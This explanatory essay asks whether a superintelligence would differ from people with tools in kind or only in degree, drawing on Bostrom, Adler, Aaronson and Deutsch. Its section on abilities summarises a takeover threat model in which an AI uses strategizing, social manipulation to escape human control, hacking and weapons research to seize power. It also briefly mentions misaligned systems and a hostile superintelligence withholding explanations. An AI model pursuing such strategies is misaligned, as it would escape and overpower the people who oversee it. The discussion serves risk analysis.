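# What a superintelligence could do that people with tools cannot, and whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

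## What is being compared

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intelligence far above the human one. Most people who use the word now mean an artificial system, either a computer program or a large collection of them, although a sufficiently enhanced human brain would count too. Nobody has built a superintelligence. But for thousands of years people have used tools and organizations to do more than their minds could do alone. They write down more than they could remember, use microscopes to see what their eyes cannot, divide work among thousands of people in a company, and now use AI programs for part of their thinking. This makes it hard to say what a superintelligence would add. It might have abilities that people with tools lack, or it might only do the same things faster and on a larger scale.

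Analysts of AI risk care about the answer because it affects whether people could defend themselves against a superintelligent system that worked against its builders, or that a small group used against everyone else. If people with tools can match whatever the system does, they can look for the same holes in their software, work out the same plans and prepare for them. If they cannot, even an early warning may not help them much. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building such systems, takes the pessimistic view that dealing with a superintelligence would resemble negotiating with a more advanced civilization. A sceptical chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, objects that people who predict great things from superintelligence seldom spell out what being "better" than humans would mean.

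### Definitions

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. The standard definition now comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", whether because it thinks faster, combines many minds or thinks better. This report uses Bostrom's definition, which excludes AlphaGo, the program that beat the best players of the board game Go, because it was superhuman at only one thing.

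In *Superintelligent*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky requires a superintelligence to beat all humans by a significant margin wherever a margin is possible. In noughts and crosses, where an attentive child can learn a perfect strategy, he requires only that it play optimally.

Good and Bostrom are both vague about the humans in the comparison. Good's machine has to beat one man at a time. Bostrom's "humans" could be average adults, the best experts or the whole species, with a pencil or a supercomputer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a more specific standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. That is at least 100,000 years of expert labour against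 about one year of the machine's.

Some definitions go further and require that humans fall short. *Keep the Future Human* defines a superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no collection of humans can. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the scientist Hector Zenil asks for flawless abstraction and prediction, a standard that excludes people by design. Both definitions guarantee a gap between superintelligence and people, so the only open question is whether anyone can build one. Bostrom's wording is more useful here because it does not settle whether organised people with good instruments could keep up.

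"Greatly exceeds" may also lack a clear meaning. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees each have capacities that suit their own lives, so intelligence seems to have many dimensions, with no single scale for ranking one mind above another. Genewein and colleagues do have a scale in mind, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over every task that a computer program could present, with more weight on simpler tasks. But they use it only to guide their thinking, not to measure anything, and they allow that real systems may be uneven, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. In practice, the comparison has to be made task by task.

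### The abilities in question

One chapter of Bostrom's book is about the skills that would matter most to an AI system with the aim of taking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, lists six of these "superpowers":

- intelligence amplification, by which the system improves its own intelligence;
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition;
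- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control;
- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, to create weapons, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, to earn the money that the rest would cost.

Human beings already do everything on this list except the first item, and with education and better tools they do some of that too. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of world civilization, so the human side of the comparison is as strong as it can be and includes every other person, institution and machine. By this definition, two equally strong AI systems on opposite sides would have no superpowers, however far both surpassed an unaided person. The skills on the list are also not fully independent, since a system that was good enough at AI research might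 build itself the social skills it lacked. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that such abilities would add up to power over people, which is a separate question.

An earlier essay with the same title as the book, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), makes the research item more concrete. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing, weapons of all kinds, the copying of human minds into computers and self-replicating space probes, all within a short time. He was describing technologies that are theoretically possible, and people might also develop them later, so the claim on this item is mostly about speed.

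*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggests other skills that humans fundamentally do not have, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, making "oracular" predictions from large volumes of data, and communicating with animals. These look like better candidates for a new ability than any of the six. But the mechanisms the paper proposes are all forms of data analysis, and for each it cites research that human scientists have begun with the help of computers. For example, an unaided person cannot read a thought from a brain scan, but laboratories have started to do so.

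### Four levels of tools

So the answer depends on which people, and on what they have in their hands. The human side can stand at any of four levels:

1. one unaided person, with a brain and whatever it remembers;
2. organised people with tools that are not AI, such as writing, instruments and ordinary computers;
3. people with narrow AI, meaning programs that do one kind of task;
4. people directing general AI, meaning systems that handle a wide range of tasks and can learn new ones.

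The second level includes institutions and norms as well as tools. Bostrom counts notepads and spreadsheets as aids to intelligence, along with scientific journals, peer review, the patent system and the norm against attacking an opponent's character in a scientific argument.

Finding the shape of a protein shows how the levels differ. A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. One unaided person cannot find this shape, because nobody can see a protein or work out its folding in their head. Organised people with instruments can find it by growing crystals of the protein, firing X-rays through them and working back from the scattered rays, which often takes months or years. At the third level, AlphaFold, a narrow AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the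 sequence of amino acids in a short computation. Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at this one job. It learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured, so the third level depends on the second. At the fourth level, a general system might also choose which proteins to study, run AlphaFold on them and plan experiments to check its predictions, with guidance from people.

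A superintelligence could do this task, which the lone person cannot do at all. It would be faster and cheaper than the laboratories. It may have little advantage over a biologist with AlphaFold, because no prediction can be better than correct, though AlphaFold still makes mistakes, so there is some room for improvement. A writer can therefore make superintelligence look miraculous by comparing it with the lone person, or ordinary by comparing it with the biologist who has AlphaFold.

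Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools when they are compared with an AI, and suggest that it depends on the task. To judge the safety of a self-driving car, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that driver is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, the comparison for questions of defence would be with people using the best tools they would really have at the time, which may well include general AI.

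At the fourth level, if the general AI is good enough, it is itself a superintelligence, and people match the machine by having one. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could reach superintelligent performance on any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task. They rule this out as against the spirit of the comparison, and their limits of ten years and 2010 technology are tight enough to prevent it. For a risk analyst, though, this case matters most, and the important question is who directs the system, because comparing abilities no longer helps much. Good had already made control a condition when he wrote, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

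Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from capability. Their scale of autonomy runs from AI as a tool, where a person controls the whole task, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent, which acts by itself. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose whether to use them. The dangers the paper lists for the highest level are misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and concentration of power. A misaligned system is no longer a tool, because no person is directing it. If power is concentrated, somebody does direct the system, and everyone else has to face it with weaker tools.

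### Time and budget

Saying that people can do something means little without a time and a budget. Bostrom gives an example from early AI, when some programs relied on something close to trying every possibility. In a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference, a search for a five-line proof has five choices at each line, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 candidates. A person who checked one a minute would finish in about 52 hours. A fifty-line proof is only ten times longer, but it has 5⁵⁰ candidates, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴. A computer that checked a billion billion every second would need about 2.8 billion years.

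The fifty-line proof is *possible in principle*, which means that even the person with the pencil would find it given unlimited time, memory and patience. It is not *possible in practice*, within a stated time and budget, or at least not by this method. Bostrom explains that a better method avoids the explosion by using the structure of the problem and earlier knowledge to skip nearly all the candidates. Mathematicians do this routinely. Two minds that could solve the same problems in principle can therefore differ enormously in what they solve in practice, if one is better at choosing which candidates to try.

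A superintelligence would face deadlines too. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* raises the possibility that a maximally intelligent system would need so much computing power and so many years that its solution to climate change would arrive too late. This objection applies most strongly to a machine of unlimited intelligence, which Bostrom's definition does not require, but it is reasonable to expect answers on human timescales, from resources that exist. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly proposes judging a system by how quickly and efficiently it acquires new skills under realistic resource limits, with less weight on any checklist of skills it already has.

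Defenders have to find a security hole before an attacker does. Being able to find it within a year doesn't protect them if an attacker finds it this afternoon.

### The human side also improves

The comparison also needs a date. Tools already let people do more than they could unaided, and the gap keeps growing, so a task that nobody can do in one decade may be routine in the next. Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold a moving target, and their definition fixes it at 2010. AlphaFold came later, so it does not count on the human side of their comparison, and a biologist who uses it today is ahead of the experts whom a superintelligence would have to beat at predicting protein structures. A system could therefore pass their test even though people now have far better tools than the test allows.

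How fast those tools spread depends partly on price. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, so almost anyone could afford abilities that only a few companies can afford now. This is an extrapolation, and the trend may not last. Cheaper AI also helps both sides of a conflict. Genewein and colleagues point out that in cyber-defence, attackers and defenders each have a reason to use much more AI, and the work may require the newest and most expensive models. They also argue that AI systems gain more from faster computers than people do. If so, the gap between AI systems and people with tools could widen even as people with tools get better every year.

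## What a difference in kind would be

The gap between AI systems and people with tools could keep widening for a century and still be a difference in degree. The philosopher Mortimer Adler examined what would make a gap a difference in kind in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about human beings and other animals. He distinguishes four ways in which two things can differ, and these apply equally well to people and machines.

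### Adler's distinctions

Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. *Intellect* (Adler, reprinted in 2020) gives the example of two runways, one longer than the other. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't. One such property is enough. Finding more makes us surer that the difference is one of kind, but it doesn't make the difference greater.

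When two things differ in degree, something could always lie between them. Adler (1966), in *The continuity of nature, part 1*, uses this to identify what he calls *apparent* differences in kind, which are differences in degree that look like differences in kind. If you black out a few bands of a rainbow, the remaining colours seem to be separate kinds, but they join up again when you restore the bands. He thought Darwin had explained species in the same way, with gaps left where the varieties that once connected them had died out.

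A *superficial* difference in kind is real, but it is explained by an underlying difference in degree, with one thing above a critical threshold and the other below it. Adler's example is ice, water and steam, which have the same molecules moving at different speeds. *Threshold difference* is a better name, because "superficial" suggests the difference is unimportant when it can matter a great deal.

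A *radical* difference in kind is one that no threshold explains. Adler admitted that he had no safe example from physics or from the rest of biology, because somebody would probably find an underlying difference in degree in any case he could think of. His one candidate was the human mind. He argued that a concept such as "dog" is universal, that everything physical is particular, and that a brain alone therefore cannot do conceptual thinking. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, replied that a brain needs only a particular state that stands for the universal, just as people use particular sounds to utter a word.

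Adler also named a result that would prove him wrong. In a 1967 lecture with the same title as the book (Adler, reprinted in 2007), he said that if a machine could converse so well that a questioner could only guess which speaker was the person, then matter can think and the human difference is superficial. He expected an answer within 50 to 150 years. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges chatted by text with a person and with the AI model GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a human character. After five minutes, the judges took the AI for the human 73% of the time. The conversations were short, but the result counts against Adler's candidate.

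A radical difference between people and a superintelligence seems unlikely because brains and computers are both physical systems, and the usual proposals for superintelligence involve faster hardware, more copies or better methods of computing. So a claim that it would differ from us in kind is nearly always a claim that a difference in degree would cross some threshold.

Differences in kind are also easy to find. Economos pointed out that a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Unless we restrict which properties count, every object differs radically from every other, because no two are in the same place at the same time. Showing that a machine has some property that people lack therefore proves little unless that property is an ability that matters for something.

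### Humans and other animals

Darwin held that human minds differ from animal minds only in degree, though he called the difference "enormous" even between an ape and the people he regarded as least civilised (quoted in Penn, 2011, *Why are we so odd?*). He saw the beginnings of speech in other animals, and attributed our greater command of it to a larger and more complex brain.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that animals are good at learning relations they can perceive, such as which of two companions is dominant, but argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds look nothing like dogs.

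Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one, an animal sees a sample such as AA and has to choose BB over CD, because the items in BB also match each other. Penn and colleagues think that animals pass in a simpler way, and they cite an experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues with two baboons and two people. The samples were sets of 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and both species learned to choose the matching set. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but they fell to chance when the two were different.

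Penn and colleagues argue that the baboons had never grasped the idea of "different" and were only judging how much variety they saw. Information theory measures variety in bits. Sixteen identical icons have 0 bits and sixteen different ones have 4, but two different icons have only 1, which is easier to mistake for 0.

The journal printed commentaries alongside the paper, several of them critical. Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming described rhesus monkeys that judged pairs of pictures as well as they judged sets of six, without the baboons' lopsided errors. Over thousands of trials, the same monkeys failed the AA-to-BB task, which chimpanzees had passed. This suggests that at least one important break falls between monkeys and apes, not between humans and all other animals.

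Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, objected that the gap looks so wide because our closest relatives are extinct. Only 40,000 years ago, people shared the planet with Neanderthals and with *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Indonesia. Part of the gap would then be a difference of degree whose intermediate steps have disappeared. Another commentary proposed that humans may have no new mental process, only a much greater capacity for ordinary association. As evidence it cited latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that infers how meanings are related from which words occur together in a large body of text.

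Penn and colleagues are closer to Darwin than their title implies. They agree that evolution leaves no unbridgeable gaps, and they describe the human advantage as a difference in the *degree* to which minds approximate a system for manipulating symbols. Adler would call this a threshold difference. Most of the fossil experts he surveyed in *Man and brute, part 1* (Adler, 1966) held a similar view, placing the threshold somewhere in the size and complexity of the brain. Nobody has established which quantity has to pass the threshold. Adler discusses the researcher John Lilly, who hoped to teach dolphins English because their brains are nearly as heavy as ours relative to their bodies. Dolphins have not learned to speak English, so that ratio is evidently not enough.

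### What the ape comparison can support

Part of the gap between us and chimpanzees lies outside the brain. This matters because people who expect a vast gap between us and a superintelligence often point to that one. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much of the gap to cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds a little more. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861, in a place where the local Yandruwandha people had long fed themselves. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe. Henrich also cites tests in which children of two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, and far better at learning from others.

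Researchers disagree about how much of the gap between human and animal minds culture explains. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, whom Penn and colleagues quote, guessed that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have mental skills not very different from an ape's. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, similarly asks whether the gap comes from symbols outside the head. Penn and colleagues think the gap is much deeper than language and culture can explain.

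If Henrich is even half right, the usual comparison between apes and humans is unfair, because it compares an ape that has only its brain with people who also have writing, schools and laboratories. We can therefore learn little from it about what a better brain would add to people who already have these things.

The comparison does support the weaker claim that a modest difference between individuals can grow into a huge one between societies. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but what they learn hardly accumulates. The actual history was surely messier, but suppose that each generation adds one new skill and passes on a fixed share of the skills it has. If it passes on half, the total levels off at 2 skills, and if it passes on 99%, roughly twice the share, the total levels off at 100, fifty times as many. The next improvement in brainpower would not necessarily have a similar effect,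 because humans already accumulate knowledge and could try to learn from whatever a superintelligence wrote down.

### Whether intelligence has a scale

A difference in degree needs a common scale, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). This is the score mentioned earlier. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every task that a computer program could present, and μ is any one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn on the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task, so it measures how complicated the task is. Each extra bit halves the task's weight. A task with a 10-bit program counts for about a thousandth of a point at most, and one with a 20-bit program for about a millionth.

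Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The score also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can give even a trivial agent a score near the top. But the score is also a sum, which is the main problem for the question of kind and degree. An agent that fails completely at a 20-bit task loses a millionth of a point, which it can make up on other tasks. Two agents can therefore have the same score even if one has an ability that the other lacks altogether.

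In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. He challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Squirrels remember the exact positions of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but they are worse than us at most other things. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities and that "smarter than humans" means nothing. He also argues from engineering that no design can be the best at everything, so a mind that does many jobs will do each of them worse than a specialist.

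*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply by a blogger called Kaura, accepts that no mind can be best at everything but denies that this offers much protection. Kaura argues that what matters in a conflict is skill at predicting and changing the world, whatever we call it. Tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can survive conditions that would kill us, but people could clear them from a square kilometre if they wanted to, and tardigrades could not do the same to us. Kaura also doubts that humans are near the best possible trade-off. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, which is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between them, and many of our limits come from bodily constraints that a computer doesn't have, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal.

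Kelly is right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on one. A system that beats people at virtually every task they care about is ahead however we weigh the tasks against each other. Kelly's trade-offs give some reason to doubt that anyone will build such a system, but they don't make the idea meaningless.

Although Kelly is a sceptic, his view also makes differences in kind easier to find. If minds are bundles of separate abilities, one bundle can contain something that another lacks, and Kelly expects engineers to invent ways of thinking found nowhere in nature. He says search engines already do something we can't when they memorise every word on six billion pages. But a person with a search engine can look those words up, so only unaided people lack this ability.

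### Thresholds

*More Is Different* (1972), by the physicist Philip Anderson, is the classic account of how more of the same can become something new. One of its examples is ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms that turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly, and a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips at ordinary temperatures. Sugar therefore has a lasting left- or right-handed form, which ammonia lacks, although the same laws govern both. More generally, Anderson argued that knowing the laws of the parts doesn't enable anyone to work out how a large collection of them will behave. His argument is a warning against assuming that a much larger mind would be a scaled-up version of a small one, but it gives no reason to expect any particular new ability.

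Ordinary work has thresholds too. If a task has 100 steps and all of them have to succeed, a worker who gets each step right 90% of the time will finish it about 0.003% of the time (0.9^100 is about 0.00003). With 99% reliability at each step, the chance of finishing is about 37%, and with 99.9% it is about 90%. Each improvement cuts the error rate per step tenfold, which is a difference in degree. But an observer who sees only whether the task gets finished will say that the first worker can't do the job and the third one can.

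This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody can correct a mistake. The second assumption matters more. If the least reliable worker can check each step and repeat the ones that failed, completing all 100 steps takes about 111 attempts. Software tests, second opinions and audits all exist to catch mistakes so that people can correct them. A threshold that stops a lone person may therefore not stop an organisation, if somebody can tell when a step has gone wrong.

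AI researchers have disagreed about thresholds of this kind. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that were missing in smaller language models and appeared, often abruptly, in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. In arithmetic, for example, the usual score gave credit only if every digit of the answer was right, and larger models did suddenly better on it. When Schaeffer and his colleagues instead counted the wrong digits, the same models improved gradually with size. As in the 100-step task, a small improvement on each digit can greatly raise the chance of getting them all right.

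So whether a jump appears can depend on the measure. That doesn't make the jump an illusion. For a bank, the strict score is the right one, because a transfer with one wrong digit is wrong. The gradual score is more useful for forecasting, because it shows progress before the ability appears.

### Three tests

Three specific questions about any ability claimed for a superintelligence are more useful than asking whether the difference is one of kind. Each requires specifying the level of tools people have.

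1. *Is the ability absent in principle?* No amount of time or patience lets an unaided person pick up a radio signal, but anyone with a receiver can do it. The theory of computational universality, that any general-purpose computer can run any program, bears on this test.
2. *Is it absent in practice?* The worker with 90% reliability could finish the 100-step task in principle but, if unable to check single steps, would need about 38,000 attempts on average to do it once. At one attempt a day, that is about a century. Most threshold differences belong here, and better tools can remove them.
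3. *Is it present, but always too late against a rival?* Here the difference is only one of degree, in speed, but in a contest it can cost as much as having no ability at all. A company that makes every invention a week after its competitor may never get a patent. Where there is no contest the same delay may hardly matter, since a vaccine that arrives a week later still protects nearly as many people.

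## The argument that people can already think anything

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, denies that a superintelligence could have any thought that is closed to people in principle. It might think faster or remember more, but he believes that people with enough help could follow it anywhere. He made the case in a book, *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), whose theme, according to Physics Today's review, is that reason has an unlimited ability to solve problems by looking for explanations. He gave shorter versions in an essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), and in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The argument has four premises:

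1. The brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. The only limits on its hardware are speed and memory.
3. People can extend both, using whatever technology the rival uses.
4. No explanation is closed to a mind that can create explanations.

Deutsch concludes that people and artificial general intelligences (AGIs) have the same range. By an AGI he means a program that creates new explanations as people do, and he did not count any AI system of 2019 as one. He thinks this argument shows that people are wrong to worry that an AGI could become so good at thinking that humans would be like insects to it.

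### Universal computers

Early calculating machines did one job each. In the 1820s the mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Difference Engine, a machine of cogs for printing mathematical tables. He later realised that a machine could do every calculation a human clerk could if it took its instructions from punched cards, chose which card to read next and punched new cards for its own use. In 1936 Alan Turing described such a machine mathematically. It reads one symbol at a time from a paper tape, looks up what to do in a fixed table of rules, writes a symbol and moves one square along. Turing proved that a single machine of this kind can imitate any other, given a description of the other machine on its tape. This property is called computational universality, and ordinary computers have it, which is why a phone needs only new software to play chess.

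Imitation works because complicated operations break down into simple ones. A machine that can only add can still multiply 7 by 6, by adding 7 six times. It would need at least a billion additions to multiply two ten-digit numbers this way, while a schoolchild who knows long multiplication needs only about a hundred small multiplications. Both get the right answer, and universality is only about whether a machine can do that, however long it takes.

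A person can run any program too. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk with pencil and paper, and anybody who can read a symbol and look up a rule can do what it does. A universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no brain or laptop has, so a brain is universal only if it has as much paper as it needs. Deutsch accepts this. He told Patel that by "any" program he meant any that speed and memory allow. His example was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Some versions of it would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve.

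Deutsch argues that any specialised part that our brains might have and a rival might lack, or the reverse, can only be another computer. If mathematical insight depended on one region of the brain, somebody born without that region could be given an artificial replacement. The region exchanges electrical signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, so a device that worked out the same signals could do its job. This assumes that a computer can calculate what neurons do, which most scientists accept, though nobody has yet simulated a whole human brain.

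Universality is too common to prove much about minds. Deutsch points out that engineers could build a universal computer from gears or water pipes. He also guesses that an ape's brain could hold a full human mind if somebody could rewire it neuron by neuron. If he is right, an ape fails to understand quantum theory because of the program its brain is running, and a superintelligence might be running a program as far beyond ours. A laptop is a universal computer even if its only program is a word processor. Installing a chess program lets the laptop play chess, but the word processor still can't. In the same way, a human brain with enough paper could run a superintelligence's program without the person's own mind having any of the superintelligence's thoughts.

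### Computable and feasible

A problem is *computable* if some program would eventually solve it, and *feasible* if some program would solve it in a reasonable time. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers have focused far more on computability than on feasibility, although nearly every problem people want to solve is computable.

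Complexity theory studies which problems are feasible to solve, based on how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Multiplying two numbers of *n* digits by the school method takes about *n*² steps, so two thousand-digit numbers take about a million. Counting up to a thousand-digit number takes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could ever finish. Theorists call growth like *n*² polynomial and treat it as manageable, while they call growth like 10ⁿ exponential and treat it as hopeless. Aaronson admits that there are exceptions, since a method with 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one with *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But he says the gap between polynomial and exponential growth is usually so vast that we have to count it as qualitative too. He compares it to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

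That second reader would come across every explanation that a superintelligence could fit into 400 pages, so in principle people could obtain all of them without help. But they would also have to read an astronomical number of nonsensical books, and many others that were well written but wrong.

Mathematicians distinguish between what they know and what they could compute. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. There is a next prime after it, and a simple program would eventually find it, but no mathematician would claim to know it. Aaronson suggests that the difference is one of feasibility. We can quickly write out the digits of the record prime, but we have no method of finding the next one that we can prove is fast.

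Aaronson also describes a machine that could hold a conversation without thinking. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits, far more than anybody could say in a lifetime. In principle, somebody could write a table that lists every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply a particular person would give at each point. A computer that looked up its replies in this table would talk exactly as that person does. The table is finite, so the task is computable, though the table would not fit into the observable universe. Aaronson uses this example against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can do things no computer can. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks a computer could never pass for a person has to argue about how much time and memory it would need.

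The same reasoning applies to people. A big enough table could hold a superintelligence's replies to every question, and a person who looked them up would answer as well as the superintelligence did. If "people can match a superintelligence" means only this, the claim is true, but nobody could make use of it.

### A language model worked out by hand

Running an AI program by hand would show the difference between computable and feasible more clearly. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates each token using stored numbers called parameters. Suppose a large model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. Each parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes roughly 98 billion operations.

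A clerk who did one step a second, without sleep or mistakes, would need about 3,100 years to produce one token. An answer of 100 tokens would take 310,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed, and the clerk would first have to process the question in the same way. Writing down 49 billion parameters, at 500 to a page, would fill 245,000 books of 400 pages. A computer that did a trillion operations a second would need about a tenth of a second for each token.

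If all 8 billion people on Earth shared the calculations perfectly, they could produce a token about every 12 seconds. In practice, they would spend nearly all their time passing numbers to each other and checking for mistakes.

The clerk could carry out every step and still not understand the answer. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The clerk is in the same position. If the question was in Chinese and the clerk reads only English, the clerk couldn't read the answer after 310,000 years of work. The clerk could read an answer in English, but would have no idea why it was right, because every step was arithmetic on two numbers and none was recognisably about the question.

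Some critics of Searle reply that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Aaronson describes another reply, that unlike a giant lookup table, a program compact enough to exist must contain representations of concepts and some capacity to reason. He finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to say whether such a program would be conscious. Whoever is right, the clerk doesn't understand, even if the whole system does.

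Deutsch could accept all of this. He reserves "thinking" for processes that create understanding, and he doesn't claim that doing sums is enough. He could add that nobody needs to repeat a long calculation if it has a short explanation.

Aaronson uses the pigeonhole principle as an example of a short explanation. If you put 20 pigeons into 19 holes, at least two must share, and most people see why as soon as they think about it. A program that tried every arrangement would have to check about 3.8 × 10²⁵ of them, which would take 1.2 billion years at a billion a second. The person and the program can compute the same things, but the person has noticed a pattern that makes the search unnecessary. Cleverer programs can skip many of the arrangements, but mathematicians have proved that large classes of these programs still need exponential time.

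This example partly supports Deutsch, because anyone who has noticed the pattern can explain it in a sentence. But it also shows that one universal computer can solve a problem far faster than another if only the first uses the pattern. A superintelligence might see other patterns that reduce a billion-year search to a moment. People could use those patterns if they found them themselves or if the superintelligence explained them, though a hostile one would have good reason not to.

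### Extending the brain

Deutsch thinks people can remove any disadvantage in speed or memory. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use that computer, or the same technology, to make our own thinking just as fast. He sees this as a continuation of what people have done since they invented writing and tallying. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human speed and memory so easily, but the conversation moved on before he explained why.

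One reason for doubt is that faster chips may speed up AI programs long before they can speed up human thinking. An AI program's owner can simply move it to a faster chip. For a person to gain the same speed, somebody would also have to connect the chip to the brain so closely that the two think as one, or copy the whole mind into a computer. Nobody knows how to do either. These inventions could arrive decades after the faster chip, or a superintelligence might have to invent them for us.

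Until then, people have to use the faster computer as an outside tool, which limits how much they gain. Suppose a person's share of a job takes a tenth of the time and a computer does the rest. Even an infinitely fast computer could make the whole job only ten times faster, because the person's share would take as long as before.

It is also unclear whether an extended person would still belong on the human side of the comparison. Aaronson raises a small version of this question when he asks why pencil and paper should count as part of a person's own ability if a computer does not. A person with a notebook still seems to belong on the human side. The answer is less clear for someone who has added so much hardware that the original brain does only a millionth of the thinking. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers enhanced humans as well as machines, so if this person could match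 a superintelligence, they would be one too, and the comparison would be between two superintelligences.

That might be good for the people who were extended, and perhaps for everyone else if the extended people stayed on their side. But anyone who was not extended would have two stronger minds to worry about.

### Differences between people

With enough time and paper, hardware is no obstacle in principle, so the argument depends on whether a mind that can create explanations can reach every explanation. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them. He infers that every thinking being, human or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that there may be parts of the world that only a superior mind could explain. Deutsch thinks we would have no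 more reason to believe in such parts than in the gods of Greek myth.

He also believes that this kind of universality arrives in a single jump, with nothing above it. His book uses numerals as an example. The Romans had to invent new symbols to write ever larger numbers, but with the ten digits 0 to 9 we can write any whole number. No later system could write more whole numbers, although it might write them more briefly. The example also suggests that such universality has limits, because the same digits could not express fractions until people agreed on a new notation, and somebody who had only thought about whole numbers would not have noticed that anything was missing.

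Patel challenged Deutsch by pointing to differences between people. He said that in one national survey, 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of literacy, which meant they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. If they couldn't, he argued, some human minds are evidently not universal.

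Deutsch replied that a problem affecting so many people had to lie in their software rather than their hardware. Software here means the programs that a brain runs, including whatever a person has learned from a culture. He said that a person whose thoughts are mostly about pride and fear could come to understand quantum computers, but would have to learn much more than some physics. He made an exception only for people with severe brain damage, who might need repairs first.

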